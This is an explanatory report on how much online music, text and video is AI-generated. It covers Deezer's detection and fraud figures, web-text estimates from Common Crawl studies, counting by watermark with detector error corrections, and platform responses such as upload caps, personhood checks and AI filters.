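| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
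| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

To count these tracks, Deezer's software looks for signatures that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, rather than relying on watermarks. It learns these signatures mostly from examples of the generators' output, as Wendel (2026) explains for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The software could therefore miss tracks from unfamiliar generators, and the count excludes songs that musicians made with some help from AI.

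Deezer judged up to 85% of plays of AI tracks fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across its catalogue (Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*). Fraudsters upload songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer.

Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, and in a statement carried by NE Herald's *Shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI generated*, it credits its own measures for their low share of plays. The low share therefore doesn't show that listeners reject AI music. New songs by unknown human musicians presumably get few plays too, so it would be fairer to compare new AI tracks with new human ones.

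AI music also reaches far more people than its share of plays suggests. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many listeners don't know they have AI-generated tracks.

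A large share of people can have at least one AI track even when very little music overall is AI-made. If everyone had 500 tracks and AI tracks were spread at random, 57% of people would have at least one when only about one track in 590 was AI-made. False alarms can also inflate the share. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand, 39% of these collections would seem to contain AI music even if none did.

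### Text: how much of the web?

Estimates for the web vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different questions.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| English pages with significant signs of AI authorship, July 2026 | 10% |
| The same, but only pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Pages in any language with AI-written or AI-edited text, August 2026 | 24% |
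| Pages only in English with such text, August 2026 | 33% |
| Websites first archived in early 2026 whose text is mostly AI-written | 21% |

The first two figures come from the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the next two from Visokay and colleagues, and the last from He and Govindan. All three studies sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The marketing software company Ahrefs reports a still higher figure, with about three quarters of new pages in 2025 containing at least some machine-written text (Uko, 2026, *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools*).

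The 10% and 33% figures for English pages are hard to reconcile because both teams used the same free detector, Open Pangram. They differ partly because of how readily each team counted a page as AI-written. The Pew Research Center reports that its settings wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. The settings that Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of old English pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language.

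Visokay and colleagues then corrected for these false alarms and for missed AI text across 5.1 million pages, and report a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the whole web. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because they used output from older models to estimate how much AI text the detectors miss. He and Govindan tried one of the same detectors, Binoculars, on 67 websites made with an AI site builder overhauled in September 2026, and their method recognised none of them. It had missed only about 2% of sites made with earlier tools. Estimates based on any of these open detectors may therefore understate how common recent AI text is.

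AI text probably makes up a smaller share of what people read online than of what is published there. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as those of a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor. Over the whole period from 2019, the most central sites had about 4% of the pages, but a reader who followed links at random would have spent 30% of their time there. Many of the peripheral pages are surely harmless.

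Search engines can bring obscure pages to a large audience. In 2025, the researchers He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Microsoft's Bing. For 44% of them, the first ten results included at least one site that was mostly AI-written. These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. The detection method wrongly classified only 0.12% of sites archived in 2014 as mostly AI-written.

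### Video: generated, recommended and watched

*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that AI video tools produce about 6.2 billion videos a year. The estimate adds up public counts from six companies and the researchers' own monitoring of two more, OpenAI's Sora and HeyGen. One product, Grok Imagine, accounts for about 60% of the total. Many of these videos may have been watched only by the person who made them.

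Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new TikTok account and judged 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) to be "AI slop", according to Net Influencer's *AI slop accounts for 59 percent of TikToks shown to new users*. On YouTube Shorts the count was 104 of 500 (21%). Staff identified the videos by eye, so they would have missed convincing ones. They also counted low-quality compilations if the script and voiceover were clearly AI-made, even if the pictures were real. Kapwing used only one account on each platform, so the results may depend heavily on the first few videos each account happened to get, and they are weak evidence about the feeds of established users.

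Kapwing's view counts are a better measure of how much attention synthetic content gets. Its review of 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels found 278 that posted only slop, with more than 63 billion views in total (RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users*). These were under 2% of the channels, but their views show that some AI video attracts a very large audience, unlike most AI music on Deezer.

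### Testing the wastewater

Susser and colleagues think watermarks suit this kind of counting better than they suit judging single items. A teacher who uses a watermark to accuse a student of cheating needs to be almost certain. A university can estimate how much coursework involves AI without that certainty, and it can respond by changing how it examines students without accusing anyone. When arXiv changed its rules, it had only a rough impression of how many AI-written surveys it was receiving, and watermarks could have helped it count them.

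A little algebra shows why a poor detector can be good enough. Suppose that a share $p$ of items are AI-made, and that the detector finds a watermark on a share $c$ of those and, by mistake, on a share $f$ of human-made items. It will flag a share

$$q = pc + (1-p)f, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 40% of AI-made items ($c$) and 1% of human-made items ($f$). If it flags 20.5% of all items, then half of them are AI-made. A random sample of 10,000 items would give this estimate to within about two percentage points, even though the detector misses 60% of the AI-made items. Visokay and colleagues' correction for detector errors uses the same idea.

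The method also works when some people remove watermarks, as long as the platform knows roughly how many do. Susser and colleagues argue that fewer people would remove them if watermarks carried no penalty, and that removing them on a large scale would be laborious.

Models that never add a watermark are a more serious problem. Suppose users switch to them and $c$ falls from 40% to 30% without the platform noticing. The detector will flag 15.5% of items, and the platform will conclude that AI content has dropped to 37% when it is still at 50%. Susser and colleagues expect unmarked content to be a small part of the total because a few companies supply most AI models. That may be right for text from the big chatbots, but the earlier survey of 50 image generators found marks in the output of only 19. A platform could check $c$ by periodically having people or a forensic detector examine a random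 sample.

Outsiders can't do any of this without a representative sample of what is on the platform, and a company may not want to publish an embarrassing number. Susser and colleagues think AI companies would resist disclosing totals less than labelling each item. They also warn that watermarks could make policymakers complacent, even though counting synthetic content doesn't reduce it.

Watermarks could also be used for surveillance. A company can give each customer's output a different watermark, which would identify both the model and the account used to make a video. This is much easier with video than with text. An employer might use such marks to monitor how staff use AI, and a government might use them to find the maker of a satirical clip. Susser and colleagues suggest that the value of this information could become the main commercial reason to adopt watermarks. A platform that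 only wants to count synthetic content could use the same watermark for every customer.

Forged watermarks can also distort the count of synthetic content. A campaign could add them to human work to make a rival's platform look full of AI content.

### Rules that act on quantity

The total volume of synthetic content can justify a rule that applies to everyone, such as a cap on uploads. Other responses require judging whether each item is synthetic, so they are limited by the weaknesses of marks and detectors.

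| Response | Must it recognise AI items? | Who might lose unfairly? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving AI items out of recommendations | Yes | People whose work the detector misjudges |
| Refusing to pay for fake plays | No | Musicians whose songs bots played without their knowledge |
| Capping uploads | No | Prolific people |
| Checking that each account belongs to a different person | No | People who need anonymity or lack documents |
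| Letting users filter out AI items | Yes | People whose work the detector misjudges |

Deezer began leaving AI songs out of its playlists and recommendations in 2025, partly to learn how many people would listen to them unprompted. About 70% of the plays turned out to be fraudulent (Michigan Public, 2025). By August 2026 the company had excluded more than 42 million tracks. AI tracks get a small share of plays, which is consistent with the exclusion working. But Deezer's figures include no comparison group of users who still got AI recommendations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

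In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels that together had 35 million subscribers and nearly five billion views, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Critics complained that the crackdown also caught legitimate creators who don't show their faces.

Music services typically pay artists from a shared pool, so a fake play takes money from everyone else, as WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points out. Suppose a pool of €10 million covers a billion plays, and 2% of them are of AI tracks. Those tracks would earn €200,000. If the service refuses to pay for the 85% of AI-track plays that are fraudulent, the tracks earn about €30,500, and the rest goes to other artists. The law firm Venable (2026) sees the main risk in how abundance changes incentives, and refusing to pay for fraudulent plays addresses the incentive directly. It also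 works against bots that play human-made songs.

Some payment rules encourage synthetic content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about AI slop, criticises TikTok for a rewards programme that pays creators mainly for going viral, which makes cheap AI video profitable. Money seems to matter on the web too, where He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of the mostly AI-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 60% of the others. Advertising networks could therefore reduce the supply by refusing to pay for mass-produced pages, whether people or AI wrote them.

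**Upload limits.** In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete tracks that were linked to fraud or had not been played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). Deletion frees storage but probably does little for human musicians, because a song that nobody plays takes no audience from them. A cap on uploads would limit tracks before they reach the catalogue, but under a cap of ten tracks a day per account, 9,000 accounts could still deliver all the AI tracks that Deezer now receives each day.

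Personhood checks can support a cap, which works only if one person can't open thousands of accounts. A platform could demand identity documents, as Chinese rules already require AI providers to do, or accept a credential from a trusted body that proves the holder is a real person without revealing their name. Either check would also make it harder to fake a consensus. But people can rent out their accounts, and a dissident may not trust anyone with the documents needed to get a credential. The check also shows only that a real person holds the account, and that person can still post AI text all day.

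Deezer planned to introduce a switch in December 2026 that removes fully AI-generated music from a user's search results. In its latest survey, 41% of streaming users wanted such a filter. The switch won't cover songs made partly with AI, which the company's chief executive told Reuters are harder to detect (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026)). The switch is too new for its effects to be known.

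A filter respects people's different tastes better than a ban does, but users have to find it and it has to work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's feed controls, notes complaints that the app's "Not Interested" button, which isn't specific to AI, doesn't stop similar videos from appearing. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* criticizes platforms for leaving curation to users, whose feeds fill with more AI content whenever they like or share some.

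Filters for pictures, video and text depend largely on marks and honest disclosure, because few platforms have a detector as specialised as Deezer's. Suppose half the items in a feed are AI-made and the platform recognises 60% of those. Someone who turns on the filter will still have a feed that is 29% AI, and may trust it more because the filter is on. Filters also give uploaders a new reason to remove marks. A hobbyist who never meant to deceive anyone may strip a watermark if keeping it means losing 41% of the audience.
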